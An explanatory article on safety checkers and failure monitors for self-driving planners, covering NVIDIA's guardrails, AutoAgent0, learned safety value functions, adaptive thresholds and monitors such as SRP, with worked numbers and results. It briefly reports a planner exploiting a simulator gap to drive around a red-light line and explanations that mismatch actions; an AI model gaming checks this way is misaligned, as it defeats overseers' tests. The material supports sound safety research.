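NVIDIA keeps the older kind of software because engineers know how to verify it. When NVIDIA launched its Halos safety system, Marco Pavone, who leads the company's research on autonomous vehicles, said that end-to-end systems "preclude traditional compositional design and verification". Engineers can't test the parts of such a system separately and combine the results. In 2026, NVIDIA described the guardrails as deterministic functions, which always produce the same output for the same input.

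The decision to switch may depend on more than fixed rules. TechInformed reported that Jensen Huang, NVIDIA's chief executive, said in January 2026 that a "policy and safety evaluator" returns control to the simpler stack when the system is "not very confident". Low confidence is a different trigger from a predicted collision, and a planner can be confident but wrong. None of these descriptions includes the evaluator's thresholds or how often it switches.

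There is little evidence yet from driverless service. The first car with the software, the Mercedes-Benz CLA, has "a very sophisticated level two system", according to the Mercedes chief executive, quoted in Constellation Research's *A look at how Mercedes Benz, Nvidia collaborated on autonomous vehicles* (2026). At level 2, a human driver must watch the road and take over when necessary, so the driver is a further safeguard. Potter reported in *Volvo, Mercedes And VW Turn To Nvidia For European Self-Driving Push* (October 2026) that none of the European robotaxi, van and truck projects using NVIDIA's platform was yet a full commercial service.

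### AutoAgent0 and the search for a way out

A car can get stuck if all it can do is brake when its checker rejects a plan. If a lorry has broken down in its lane, the planner may keep producing plans that would hit the lorry, and the checker will keep rejecting them. *AutoAgent0* (2026), published in October by researchers at UCLA and other American universities, adds a search for another route.

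The system leaves the learned planner unchanged. A separate detector, supported by cross-checks between cameras and lidar, builds a description of the scene, and a rule-based checker scores each trajectory against it:

score = NC · DAC · TTC_VRU · (5 TTC + 5 EP + 2 LK) / 12

NC is 0 if the trajectory leads to a predicted collision and 1 otherwise. DAC is 1 if the trajectory ends in a driving or parking lane, 0.5 on the shoulder and 0 off the road. TTC_VRU is 0 if the time to collision with a pedestrian would be too short. These three terms multiply the rest, so a zero in any of them rejects the trajectory. The terms in brackets reward a safe time to collision (TTC), progress along the route (EP) and staying near the centre of a lane (LK).

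The checker accepts any trajectory that scores at least 0.43. A car that stops safely in its lane makes no progress, but still scores 7/12, or 0.58, and passes. If two of the three terms in brackets are zero, the score can't exceed 5/12, or 0.42, and the trajectory fails.

When every proposal fails, a vision-language model, which interprets images and text together, uses the camera view to choose one of fifteen manoeuvres, such as waiting, reversing or passing an obstacle on the left. Ordinary software turns this choice into several precise trajectories, and the checker scores them by the same rules. If they all fail, the model receives the reasons and chooses again. If the search finds no acceptable trajectory, the car brakes.

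The researchers tested AutoAgent0 on Fail2Drive, a set of 200 simulated routes in CARLA, half of them with unusual hazards such as animals crossing or an image of a road painted on a wall. A route counted as a success only if the car finished it without colliding, breaking a traffic rule or getting stuck. Adding AutoAgent0 raised the success rate of the SparseDriveV2 planner from 63.4% to 83.4%. The rate rose from 32.0% to 69.0% for UniAD, the weakest planner, and from 85.0% to 90.3% for BridgeDrive, the strongest.

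The researchers also added the parts one at a time to SparseDriveV2:

| Configuration | Collisions per route | Successful routes |
|---|---|---|
| Planner alone | 0.445 | 63.4% |
| With the rule-based checker | 0.095 | 60.0% |
| With a better description of the scene as well | 0.050 | 74.0% |
| With the recovery search as well | 0.145 | 83.4% |
| Full system, given perfect information about the scene | 0.110 | 90.3% |

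The rules alone prevented nearly four-fifths of the collisions, but the car completed slightly fewer routes because it could only brake. Adding the recovery search got the car moving again but nearly tripled the collisions, because going around an obstacle is riskier than waiting behind it.

When the vision-language model could try again but wasn't told why its last choice had been rejected, its success rate was 77.3%. Giving it the written reasons for each rejection raised the rate to 83.4%, though collisions rose slightly.

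These results do not yet apply to a moving car, because the simulator was paused while the vision-language model answered, which typically took about four seconds. A real car travelling at 20 metres per second would cover more than 80 metres in that time. The researchers acknowledge that a deployed version would need a separate low-level safety system running continuously.

They also tested a plain RSS checker around the same planner on 160 of the routes, and it lowered the success rate from 63.8% to 55.6%. Its settings, which included a one-second response time, would require a gap of 56.5 metres in the example above, so excessive caution probably caused some of the drop. The test was also not entirely fair to RSS, because a braking request took effect only if it scored higher than the planner's own trajectory. In one scene with crossing animals, a braking request from RSS was overruled.

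### Why developers add learned checks

Fixed rules are easy to inspect. An engineer can read the rule that caused a rejection, change it and predict the effect. The rules also work the same way whether the planner has copied a misleading cue, exploited a gap in its reward or drifted into an unfamiliar state.

Fixed rules can still fail when their input is wrong, and that input usually comes from trained networks. In the RSS example, if the car overestimates the front car's speed by 2 metres per second, the formula gives a safe distance of 38 metres instead of 43. Giving *AutoAgent0* perfect information raised its success rate by almost seven percentage points. Adjusting its recovery rules would probably add less if the car had not seen the hazard. Wrong predictions can also mislead the rules. *AutoAgent0*'s checker assumes that a pedestrian who is standing still will stay there, so it does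 not treat a child about to step off the kerb as an obstacle until the child moves.

On 34 of the Fail2Drive routes, AutoAgent0 also measured the trade-off between missed dangers and false alarms by varying the score a trajectory needed to pass. With a passing score of 0.43, there were 0.059 collisions per route and two cars got stuck. At 0.84, there were no collisions, but 12 cars got stuck.

Fixed rules also miss hazards they don't cover. In *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, Tsai and Hariri (2026) gave a simulated car faulty instructions, such as to skip a required checkpoint or enter a restricted area. Across 108 runs for each method, checkers that monitored only collisions and similar dangers detected none of these faults. A checker with added rules about the route detected faults in 59% of runs, and the share of successful trips rose from 44% to 73%.

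A rule can miss even a hazard it was written to catch, because of how it measures that hazard. With SparseDriveV2, the AutoAgent0 checker's on-road test covers only the final point of a trajectory, so a path that cut across an empty pavement and returned to the lane could pass.

Engineers can keep adding rules, but they have to think of each hazard and define it precisely. A network can instead learn from thousands of simulated emergencies and their outcomes which situations tend to end in a crash, including combinations of speed, position and road layout that no rule covers. It can also avoid unnecessary caution. The following-distance formula accounts only for braking, so it requires 43 metres even when the car could steer into an empty lane beside it. A network trained on both braking and steering could allow a shorter gap there and require a longer one when the next lane is full. Its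 judgements would not be proven correct, which is a reason to keep the fixed rules running alongside it.

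## Checkers that learn from simulated crashes which states are unsafe

The distance to an obstacle is a poor measure of danger because it leaves out the car's speed and how much the car can still brake or steer. Suppose a lorry has stopped 30 metres ahead of a car that can brake at 6 metres per second squared and has no room to steer around it. At 15 metres per second, the car needs 18.75 metres to stop and has about 11 metres to spare. At 20 metres per second, it needs 33.3 metres, so it will hit the lorry at about 14 miles an hour even if it brakes at once. A checker that only required a gap of 25 metres would classify the car as safe at both speeds.

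An engineer can easily calculate the stopping distance in this case. The calculation is much harder on a wet bend with a cyclist alongside, where braking, steering and the cyclist's next move all matter. A network can learn from simulated crashes to judge whether such a state is unsafe.

### The smallest margin still to come

The method starts with a margin, l(s), where s is the state of the scene, such as the positions and speeds of the car and everything near it. The margin is positive when the car is clear of obstacles and negative in a crash. In the lorry example, the margin is the gap to the lorry. A negative gap is the extra distance the car would have needed to stop in time.

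The safety value function, V(s), is the smallest margin the car will reach if it acts as safely as it can from now on:

V(s) = max over all ways of driving of [ min over all future times of l ]

The margin is 30 metres for both cars, but V is 11.25 metres for the slower car and −3.33 metres for the faster one. The faster car has not crashed yet, but it can no longer avoid crashing.

*Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025) shows the same difference with a simulated robot arm that reached between two upright blocks. In one run, a network trained to recognise fallen blocks gave a warning at step 28, when the blocks were lying flat. The value function marked the state as unsafe at step 14, when the blocks had only begun to tip.

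### One update with numbers

Calculating V directly would mean trying every way of driving from every state. Reinforcement learning works one step at a time instead. The smallest margin from now on is either the margin now or the smallest margin from the next state on, whichever is lower. Researchers usually add a discount factor, γ, which is slightly below 1:

V(s) = (1 − γ) l(s) + γ min{ l(s), max over a of V(s′) }

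Here a is an action, such as braking, and s′ is the state that follows it. A backup is one use of this formula to revise a state's value.

Suppose the car makes a decision every half-second and can either brake or hold its speed. If the slower car brakes, it covers 6.75 metres in that time, leaving a gap of 23.25 metres and a speed of 12 metres per second. It needs another 12 metres to stop, so the next state has a value of 11.25 metres. Holding its speed would give a next state worth only 3.75 metres, so the formula uses the value for braking. With γ = 0.99, the updated value is 0.01 × 30 + 0.99 × 11.25, or 11.44 metres. The same steps give these results for both cars:

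| | Car at 15 m/s | Car at 20 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Margin now | 30 m | 30 m |
| Value of the next state if the car brakes | 11.25 m | −3.33 m |
| Value of the next state if it holds its speed | 3.75 m | −13.33 m |
| Updated value with γ = 0.99 | 11.44 m | −3.00 m |
| Updated value with γ = 0.9 | 13.13 m | 0.00 m |

Discounting makes the values too optimistic because it mixes the present margin into them. With γ = 0.9, the faster car gets a value of zero after one backup, and further backups would make it positive, even though the car is certain to crash.

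Researchers accept this distortion because discounting makes the repeated updates settle on one answer. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Collision Avoidance* (Jiang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) proves that each full round of updates multiplies the largest error by γ or less. Halving the error therefore takes at most 7 rounds with γ = 0.9 and at most 69 with γ = 0.99. Moving γ closer to 1 slows learning, but *Deep QP Safety Filter* (Kim and Kim, 2026) shows that the result approaches the true value.

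### Why the training data must contain crashes

A computer can store V in a table if the state consists of only a few numbers. The limit is about six, according to Oh, Lidard and colleagues (2025), in *Safety with Agency*. They described the state of a car in the racing simulator Assetto Corsa with 133 numbers, including its speed, the slip of its tyres and its distance from the track edges, so they trained a network to estimate the values. The network learns Q(s, a), the value of taking action a now and acting as safely as possible afterwards. The training loop has four steps:

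1. The simulated car takes an action, and the program stores the state, the action, the margin and the next state.
2. The program picks a random batch of stored steps and uses the discounted formula to calculate a target for each, with the network's current estimate as the value of the next state.
3. It adjusts the network so that its estimates move closer to the targets.
4. It adjusts a second network, which chooses the car's actions, to prefer actions with higher values.

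The second network becomes the fallback, which a failure monitor, a checker that only predicts the planner's failures, does not have.

At first, the network's estimates are little better than guesses, and only the margins are reliable. When the car leaves the track, the margin turns negative, and the step that led there gets a low value. Later updates lower the values of earlier steps, back to the last moment when the car could have stayed on the track.

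The data must contain crashes because the formula can never produce a number lower than the lowest margin or estimate that goes into it. If all the margins and first estimates were positive, every target would be positive too, and the checker would have no basis for rejecting anything. The data must also show what different actions lead to in similar states, because the formula uses the best of them. Developers need a simulator for this because they can't arrange thousands of crashes on real roads.

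Even in a simulator, useful crashes have to be set up. Assetto Corsa puts a crashed car back on the track at a standstill, where it is in little danger. Oh and colleagues therefore had another network drive the car for up to 25 seconds to reach racing speed. They then made it drive badly on purpose by choosing random actions, the actions with the lowest estimated values, or a mixture of both. In some runs, they held the throttle fully open to imitate a driver who misses the braking point before a corner. Normal training began once the car was in a state the network rated as dangerous. The whole process took 12.8 million training steps and lasted more than three weeks, mainly because the simulator could not run faster than real time.

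In city traffic, developers also need to find the situations that lead to crashes, which is the purpose of scenario search.

Jiang and colleagues at Tsinghua University learned their safety values from recordings of a real vehicle in extreme driving. This avoids errors in a simulator's tyre physics, but a fixed set of recordings doesn't show what would have happened if the driver had acted differently. A network can easily overestimate the safety of actions missing from the data. To limit this, they estimated the value of each state mainly from the safer actions in the recordings, without searching every possible action. They also gave extra weight to states close to the boundary between safe and unsafe.

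### When the checker should step in

In use, the checker, which researchers usually call a safety filter, compares the value of the proposed action with a threshold. If the value is high enough, the car carries out the action. Otherwise, the checker takes the action it estimates to be safest. Suppose the planner in the slower car proposes holding its speed for another half-second, which has a value of 3.75 metres. The checker would allow this with a threshold of 2 metres but would brake with a threshold of 5 metres.

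The self-driving company Nuro used an earlier version of this rule to choose between whole trajectories. In *CIMRL* (Booher, Rohanimanesh and colleagues, 2024), a network trained by imitation proposed several trajectories, and a "risk critic" trained in simulation scored each one. The planner chose among the trajectories below the risk limit, but if there were none, a recovery network chose a trajectory to reduce the risk. The critic estimated the total future penalty for collisions, with later ones counting for less, whereas a safety value function estimates the smallest margin.

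In Waymax, a simulator built on Waymo's recordings, Nuro's system collided in 16.8% of scenes, compared with 41.3% for the imitation network alone. However, standard reinforcement learning had a collision rate of 18.0%, so much of the gain may have come from closed-loop training rather than the critic. Nuro's system also left the road in 21.7% of scenes, compared with 14.2% for the imitation network. On 30,000 difficult scenes from Nuro's own collection, it had 18% fewer collisions than its imitation baseline and got stuck 45% less often. The other road users did not react in these tests. Nuro then ran the system on public roads, but the paper gives no results from those drives.

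The threshold rule can make a car brake or swerve very suddenly. If the threshold is zero, the checker does nothing while the value falls and then takes full control at the last moment. Oh and colleagues compared this last-resort checker with a smoother one that steps in earlier. At each step, the smoother checker picks the action closest to the driver's choice that satisfies

Q(s, a) ≥ 0.7 V(s)

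The action must therefore preserve at least 70% of the current safety value. The slower car in the lorry example has a safety value of 11.25 metres, so its action must have a value of at least 7.9 metres. Holding speed for half a second has a value of only 3.75 metres, so the smoother checker would already apply some braking.

The researchers tested the two checkers with 83 people driving in the racing simulator. Each person drove for five minutes without help, then ten minutes with the smoother checker, the last-resort checker or no checker, and then another five minutes without help. The margin was the distance to the track edge or to the one opposing car, whichever was smaller. Humans took the planner's place in this experiment, but the checkers work the same way with either, because their only inputs are the state and the proposed action.

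With the smoother checker, drivers left the track significantly less often than with no checker, and their total failures were close to zero. The smoother checker changed the driver's input during 30.3% of the session, compared with 19.7% for the last-resort checker, but its changes were about 40% smaller on average. Drivers also felt more in control with it.

Neither checker significantly reduced collisions with the opposing car. The researchers suggest two possible reasons. They had not trained the checker against an opponent trying to cause a crash, and people who overtook in unusual places often went off the track, which may have kept collisions low even without a checker. The study therefore supports the use of learned checkers for staying on a familiar track, but gives little evidence about avoiding other vehicles.

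### Hazards that are hard to express as a distance

A car can avoid an obstacle and still crash if the manoeuvre makes it spin, as a hard swerve on ice might. Jiang and colleagues therefore combined the gap between the car and the obstacle with a measure of how close the car is to losing stability. Their safety value indicates whether the car can keep both within their limits over the next few moments, even with disturbances such as an uneven road.

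They used this value to train a network that steers around obstacles, adding a penalty whenever the car entered a state from which it might not be able to stay safe. They didn't use it to block actions while the car was driving. They tested the trained network in simulation and in a real vehicle on slippery surfaces. It reached its goal more often than the methods they compared it with, steered more smoothly and kept larger margins. However, the training scenario was limited to a straight road with an obstacle, and the network controlled only the steering while a separate controller held the speed steady.

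Some hazards are easy to recognise but hard to describe with a formula. Nakamura and colleagues studied a robot arm that had to lift an open bag of Skittles without spilling any. They trained a world model, a generative model that predicts how a scene will change as the robot acts, on 1,300 recordings from the arm's cameras. In 150 of the recordings, the arm picked up the bag and spilled sweets. The researchers labelled the images that showed a spill and trained another network to recognise spills in the world model's compressed description of the scene. That network's output served as the margin. The checker then learned its safety values from imagined actions inside the world model, so the arm didn't have to spill more sweets.

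The method, called Latent Safety Filters, produced two results that are easy to misread as evidence about road safety:

- It achieved an F1 score of 0.984 when sorting the states of a simulated toy car into safe and unsafe. The car moved at a constant speed and had to avoid one fixed obstacle. The F1 score combines the share of states called safe that really are safe with the share of all safe states that the checker recognises, and 1 is perfect. The checker wrongly called 0.3% of all states safe and 2.1% unsafe.
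- It reduced the number of attempts in which the arm spilled sweets by 63.6%, from 11 out of 15 to 4 out of 15. The researchers had deliberately trained the arm's planner with a sealed bag, so it had never learned to avoid spills. In three of the four remaining failures, only one Skittle fell out.

When the planner was already good, the arm spilled one Skittle in 15 attempts with the checker and one in 15 without it, and the checker didn't hinder the arm.

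The checker also worked with Skittles bags of other colours, but it failed to prevent spills from two kinds of M&M's bag. These bags were stiffer, and the world model had no data on how they moved. In another test, the researchers trained the toy car's world model on data with no right turns. The checker then rejected states from which the car could only escape by turning right. Gaps in the training data can therefore cause both missed dangers and false alarms. A self-driving car's checker might similarly miss dangers involving an unfamiliar trailer or an unusually slippery road.

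### Thresholds that adjust to the checker's errors

The right threshold depends on how large the network's errors are, which varies between situations. Nakamura and colleagues tested SQRL, a checker that estimates the risk of a future violation, on the task with the upright blocks. When they halved its risk limit from 0.1 to 0.05, the share of attempts in which the arm knocked over a block fell only from 28% to 22%, while the share in which it knocked over nothing but failed to finish the task rose from 4% to 70%. With their own checker, the arm knocked over a block in 20% of attempts and finished the task in all the others, but they had also chosen that checker's threshold by hand.

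A checker can instead adjust its threshold as it runs. *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai, 2026) does this with conformal inference, a statistical method that uses past errors to set a margin of error for the next prediction. After each action, the checker compares the value it predicted with the value calculated from what happened next. If it often overestimates safety, it raises the threshold for the planner's next action.

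The user chooses a target error rate, α. At each step, the checker adds an allowance to the threshold, large enough to cover most of its past overestimates. An error occurs when a new overestimate is larger than the allowance. The checker then updates a working error rate, α_t, which sets the size of the next allowance:

α_(t+1) = α_t + λ (α − err_t)

Here err_t is 1 after an error and 0 otherwise, and λ controls how fast α_t changes. With α = 0.2 and λ = 0.05, an error lowers α_t by 0.04, and a step without an error raises it by 0.01. Lowering α_t increases the allowance and makes the checker more cautious. Four steps without an error raise α_t by as much as one error lowers it, so over time about one step in five is an error. If α_t falls far enough, the checker rejects the planner's action whatever its value.

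The researchers prove that the error rate approaches α over a long run, even if conditions change. The planner's action should therefore lower the learned safety value below the chosen minimum in at most a share α of steps over that run. This is a weak guarantee. With α = 0.1 and ten decisions a second, it would allow an average of one such step every second, and these steps could all occur in the same emergency. The guarantee also applies to the network's estimates of safety, not to actual crashes. If the network gives a dangerous state and the one after it the same high value, the checker finds no error.

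In a simulated task with obstacles, the adaptive checker was more cautious than a fixed threshold, but both made the car much less useful:

| Checker | Unsafe steps out of 1,000 | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|
| None | 287.2 | 5.92 |
| Fixed threshold | 140.1 | 1.16 |
| Adaptive threshold, α = 0.5 | 54.1 | 0.96 |
| Adaptive threshold, α = 0.1 | 19.9 | 0.80 |

The researchers counted a step as unsafe when the learned value was negative, so the results depend on the same network the checker uses. In a simpler simulation, they randomly disturbed the car's speed and steering. Out of about 600 steps, 3.4 were unsafe with a fixed threshold and 2.4 with an adaptive one. An adaptive threshold can make a learned checker stricter when its predictions start to go wrong, but it can't fix a poor safety value function.

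### What the proofs cover

With an exact value function, a checker could avoid both missed dangers and false alarms. Kim and Kim explain that V(s) is zero or higher if and only if some way of driving from state s keeps the car safe forever. These states form the largest set within which the car can always remain safe, and from each of them at least one action keeps the car in the set. If the car starts in this set, a checker that blocks only the actions leading out of it will prevent every crash and still allow every action that leaves the car a way to stay safe.

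Like RSS, even an exact value function depends on assumptions about how other people behave. Oh and colleagues decided against training their racing checker for the worst possible opponent because doing so would have made overtaking impossible.

When a network estimates V, the updates are no longer guaranteed to settle on the right answer, because the proof assumes that the program can correct the value of every state and action. A network learns from a sample of these and estimates the rest. The search for the best action makes the errors worse because it tends to pick actions whose values are overestimated.

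Oh and colleagues ran into this problem in the racing simulator. When they searched all possible actions for the permitted one closest to the driver's choice, safety was unsatisfactory. They then limited the search to 2,000 combinations of the driver's action and the fallback's action, from entirely one to entirely the other. The low failure rate in their study depended on this restriction as well as on the learned values.

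The fallback can also fail. Nakamura and colleagues started their toy car in 250 states from which a perfect controller could have kept it safe. The learned fallback failed in 10 of them, and a version that received the car's exact position instead of camera images still failed in 4. The researchers acknowledge that their system has no formal safety guarantee in practice, because the world model, the spill detector and the value function can all be wrong.

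### Training the planner with the checker in place

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) proves that, under certain conditions, a planner can learn to drive well even when a checker blocks some of its actions during training. Developers can build the checker first, then train the planner with ordinary reinforcement learning while the checker corrects its actions. If they keep the same checker in place on the road, the planner can eventually perform as well as the best planner that never causes a failure.

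During training, the planner can propose any action, but the checker replaces each unsafe action with a safe one, and the planner receives the reward for the action the car carries out. Because every safe action is still available and no unsafe action is ever carried out, the planner has the same choices as one that follows the safety rules by itself, so the best possible score is also the same. The proof also shows that a planner that comes within a small amount of the best score with the checker in place comes within the same amount of the best score any safe planner could achieve.

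The proof depends on these assumptions:

- The checker is perfect. It changes an action only if the action could take the car out of the largest safe set, and the replacement always keeps the car inside.
- Every training run starts in a safe state.
- The way the world responds to the car's actions does not change over time, and neither do the rewards.
- The rewards have a finite limit, and the learning method is one that would find the best solution in an ordinary task of this kind.

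The researchers tested the approach on simulated robots in Safety Gymnasium, a standard set of tasks. They recorded no safety violations during training, and the final planners performed at least as well as those trained without a checker.

This separation could let a developer keep the same checker when the planner changes. The assumptions are hard to meet in traffic, though. A learned checker is not perfect, and other drivers may change their behaviour as they get used to driverless cars. The first assumption rules out any action with even a tiny chance of leading to an unavoidable crash, which could exclude most normal driving. The result also doesn't establish how long training will take.

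A checker that raises too many false alarms blocks some of the best safe actions, so the planner can't learn to use them. If the checker misses a danger, the planner can learn to exploit the mistake, much as the planner in Tartu learned to drive around the red-light line. The checker could then make errors more often on the road than it did when developers tested it alone.

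## Monitors that learn to predict a planner's failures

A safety value function estimates whether the car could still avoid a crash, but not whether the planner will avoid one. In the lorry example, the slower car could still stop in time, so its state is safe. But if its planner tends to overlook stationary lorries, the car will crash anyway. A failure monitor learns from one planner's past failures to recognise when that planner is about to fail again.

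To train a monitor, engineers run the planner through many simulated routes and record its internal signals or its outputs at every step. When the car crashes or breaks a traffic rule, they label the last few seconds before the failure as dangerous. They then train a small model to tell those moments from the rest, without changing the planner. In use, the monitor calculates a risk score at each step and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold.

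### Why each planner needs its own monitor

Engineers can train a monitor on a planner's mistakes without foreseeing or understanding them, so the method suits errors that no human driver would make. For example, the SafetyNet planner tends to get too close to buses, and few engineers would think to write a rule about that. A monitor trained on that planner's collisions could learn that the risk is higher when a bus is alongside, even if nobody knew why the planner gets too close.

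The simulator still has to detect the failure. The Tartu planner drove around the red-light line without a penalty, so a monitor trained on that simulator's penalties would have classified the manoeuvre as normal driving.

A monitor can also go out of date when developers update the planner, because the new version may fail in different situations and its internal signals may mean different things. The evidence for this comes from robot arms and uses ROC-AUC, the probability that a monitor scores a randomly chosen dangerous example higher than a randomly chosen safe one. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

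*Streaming Failure Forecasting* (Jadhav, Beriwala and colleagues, 2026) studied failure monitors using 434 recorded runs of four models that control robot arms. On the task they were trained on, the monitors had an average ROC-AUC of 0.62. After a switch to another task and another version of the model, the average fell to 0.536, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing. When the researchers adjusted only the last layer of each monitor after every run, using the run's success or failure as the label, the average after the switch was 0.656. The task and the model changed together, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of a model update. Cars would also provide failure labels much more slowly, because they fail far less often than these arms.

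Moving a monitor to a different planner takes engineering work as well. In *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2025) built a monitor, RiskMonitor, for four planners. For each one, they had to find the right signals in the planner's code and work out how its predictions were represented. A monitor that receives only camera views and proposed actions avoids this step. *ReAP* (2026) describes a robot monitor of this kind that still worked with a second control model without retraining, though less well.

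### The Structured Representation Probe

In *SRP*, Liang, Lou and colleagues (2026) trained a very small monitor, the Structured Representation Probe (SRP), on the planners DriveTransformer, UniAD and VAD. Each planner represents the scene internally as a set of elements, each of which is a list of numbers. An element describes either another road user, the car's own motion and plans, or the road. SRP gives each element a risk score, which is a weighted sum of its numbers, and it learns separate weights for the three kinds of element.

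SRP then combines the scores with a formula called log-mean-exp:

g = τ log [ (1/N) Σ exp(ℓᵢ / τ) ]

Here ℓᵢ is the score of element i, N is the number of elements, and τ controls how strongly the highest scores dominate. The researchers set τ to 1. A final step converts g into a risk between 0 and 1.

Suppose a scene has 100 elements. Ninety-nine are harmless, with scores of −4, and one is a motorcycle on a collision course, with a score of 4. Averaging the scores would give a risk of 0.02, almost the same as without the motorcycle. Log-mean-exp gives 0.36. Without the division by N, 100 harmless elements would produce a risk of 0.65, and the monitor would raise alarms simply because a street was busy.

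The researchers ran each planner on 220 routes in CARLA, using 132 for training, 44 for choosing settings and 44 for testing. They labelled a moment as dangerous if, within the next two seconds, the car collided with something, ran a red light or stop sign, or left its route. During training, SRP also predicted whether the coming failure would be a collision with a road user, a collision with a fixed object, or a broken rule. This extra task raised its ROC-AUC on DriveTransformer from 0.793 to 0.833.

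Temporal consistency was the best of the existing monitors that the researchers tried on DriveTransformer. It raises its risk score when the planner's recent plans and controls keep changing. This table compares the two monitors. The last two columns use thresholds that the researchers fixed before the test, at which the monitors gave false alarms in 4.3% to 5.8% of safe moments.

| Planner | ROC-AUC, SRP | ROC-AUC, temporal consistency | Failures caught, SRP | Failures caught, temporal consistency |
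|---|---|---|---|---|
| DriveTransformer | 0.833 | 0.715 | 43.7% | 60.1% |
| UniAD | 0.868 | 0.751 | 76.5% | 55.7% |
| VAD | 0.853 | 0.810 | 81.2% | 69.8% |

On DriveTransformer, SRP had a higher ROC-AUC but caught fewer failures. ROC-AUC counts every moment separately, whereas one alarm is enough to catch a failure. SRP flagged about twice as many of the dangerous moments, but those moments came from fewer failures.

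SRP adds little computing time. Calculating the score took 6.47 milliseconds on DriveTransformer, or 2.67% of the planner's own running time. The share was 1.58% on VAD and 0.20% on UniAD.

The monitors also worked on routes they had not been trained on. On 220 new routes from the same benchmark, their ROC-AUC ranged from 0.807 to 0.923, and with the original thresholds they caught 69% to 72% of failures. On 20 routes from another CARLA benchmark, their ROC-AUC ranged from 0.769 to 0.878, and they caught 50% to 68% of failures. All the routes were in the same simulator, and the planners had not changed, so the results don't show that SRP would work on real roads or after a planner is updated.

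In the main test, SRP caught failures only about 1.4 to 1.7 seconds ahead on average, counting just the alarms within the two-second window. A car travelling at 20 metres per second covers 28 metres in 1.4 seconds but needs 33 metres to stop if it brakes at 6 metres per second squared, so it would still hit a stationary obstacle at about 18 miles an hour. Liang and colleagues did not connect the alarms to a fallback, so their tests don't show how many failures a warning would have prevented.

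### Whether internal signals add anything

A monitor that uses a planner's internal signals may learn little more than it could from the car's speed and planned path. Advani, Hogale and Kumar (2026) tested this in *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving*, using the planner VAD and nuScenes, a set of real recordings. They trained one monitor on 512 numbers from inside the planner. They trained a second on just 24 numbers describing the car's current motion, its driving command (such as "turn left") and VAD's proposed trajectory, and a third on both sets.

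In one of the main tests, a failure meant that VAD's trajectory was on average more than 2 metres from the human driver's path over three seconds. The monitor with internal signals had a ROC-AUC of 0.868, compared with 0.924 for the monitor without them and 0.917 for the combined monitor. In a separate test on LaneSegNet, a network that maps the lanes around the car, internal signals again added no clear benefit.

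Disagreement with a human driver is a poor definition of failure. After three seconds, VAD's planned position was more than a metre ahead of or behind the human driver's in 79% of the cases examined, often only because the two chose slightly different speeds. It is also unsurprising that a monitor can predict this disagreement from the planned trajectory, since that is one of the two trajectories being compared.

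Advani and colleagues therefore also tested two physical hazards. For plans that would pass within a metre of another road user, the monitors with and without internal signals scored almost the same, 0.705 and 0.703. For plans that would touch the edge of the road when the human driver did not, the scores were 0.780 with internal signals, 0.818 without them and 0.802 with both kinds of input. These results are harder to dismiss, because the monitor without internal signals had no information about other vehicles or the road edge.

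They also found that a monitor can score well by recognising the type of manoeuvre. In this test, a failure was a trajectory whose final direction differed from the human driver's by more than 10 degrees. The monitor with internal signals scored 0.910, but one that received only the driving command scored 0.795. Such failures are rare on straight roads and common in turns, so a monitor can do well by giving every turn a high risk score. On strongly curved paths, where it would have to tell good turns from bad ones, every monitor performed close to chance. They report this effect for the direction test, and it does not explain all their other results.

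The audit used open-loop recordings, while SRP learned from crashes and violations in closed-loop simulation, so the audit doesn't refute SRP. But it shows that the SRP experiments lack a comparison with a monitor trained on the car's motion, command and trajectory together. Two results suggest that the gap would be smaller. When Liang and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the temporal-consistency measurements for DriveTransformer, ROC-AUC rose from 0.715 to 0.791. SRP's performance also fell the most when they removed the elements describing the car itself.

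Internal signals can't reveal a hazard that the planner has not registered. *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) found that driving networks often fail to form timely predictions of surrounding vehicles before near-collisions. In Xiong and colleagues' tests, 11% to 21% of collisions involved an object that the planner had not detected. A version of RiskMonitor that used only internal signals caught a smaller share of these collisions than of the others at the same false-alarm rate.

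### Comparing a planner's stated reasons with its trajectory

Some recent planners write a short explanation before they produce a trajectory, so a monitor can also check whether the two agree. If the explanation is "change lane left" and the trajectory stays in the lane, one of them must be wrong. This kind of monitor doesn't need recordings of failures.

In *Drive the Thoughts*, Yu, Feng and Elbaum (2026) collected 150 explanations and trajectories from Alpamayo 1.5, an NVIDIA planner, in simulated scenes built from real drives. They first judged the explanations alone and found a third unreliable, mostly because they described something the camera images did not support, such as a vehicle "directly ahead" that was in the next lane. Only 16 of the 42 explanations of lane changes were reliable.

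Of the 100 reliable explanations, 26 did not match the trajectory. Seven of those 26 trajectories (27%) were unsafe, compared with 2 of the 74 (3%) that matched. A mismatch is therefore a warning sign, but most mismatches were harmless, and a planner can also explain a dangerous manoeuvre accurately before carrying it out.

To automate the comparison, the researchers gave a language model the explanation and the trajectory and asked it to score how well they matched. Bends in the road caused many errors. In one case, the explanation was "nudge left" to avoid a bin, but the trajectory ended 6.58 metres to the right of the car's original heading because the road curved right. Relative to the lane centre, the car had moved left, consistent with the explanation, from 0.96 metres right to 0.54 metres left. After the researchers added lane positions, the most accurate version caught 21 of the 26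 mismatches and wrongly flagged 4 of the 74 matches, down from 15.

That version flagged 7 of the 9 unsafe trajectories, but also 18 of the 91 safe ones. Speed is also a problem. The planner produces a new trajectory every tenth of a second, but one language model took 3.75 seconds to judge each pair. A model that returns probabilities instead of text took about a tenth of a second, but wrongly flagged 22 of the 74 matching pairs. People had also removed the unreliable explanations beforehand, which a car would have to do itself.

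### Why most alarms are false

Even a good monitor will raise mostly false alarms if failures are rare. Suppose a monitor examines separate two-second windows of driving, catches 90% of those that precede a failure, and raises a false alarm in 1% of the others. This table shows what happens over a million windows:

| Windows that precede a failure | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
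|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 90,000 | 9,000 | 91% |
| 1 in 100 | 9,000 | 9,900 | 48% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 900 | 9,990 | 8.3% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |

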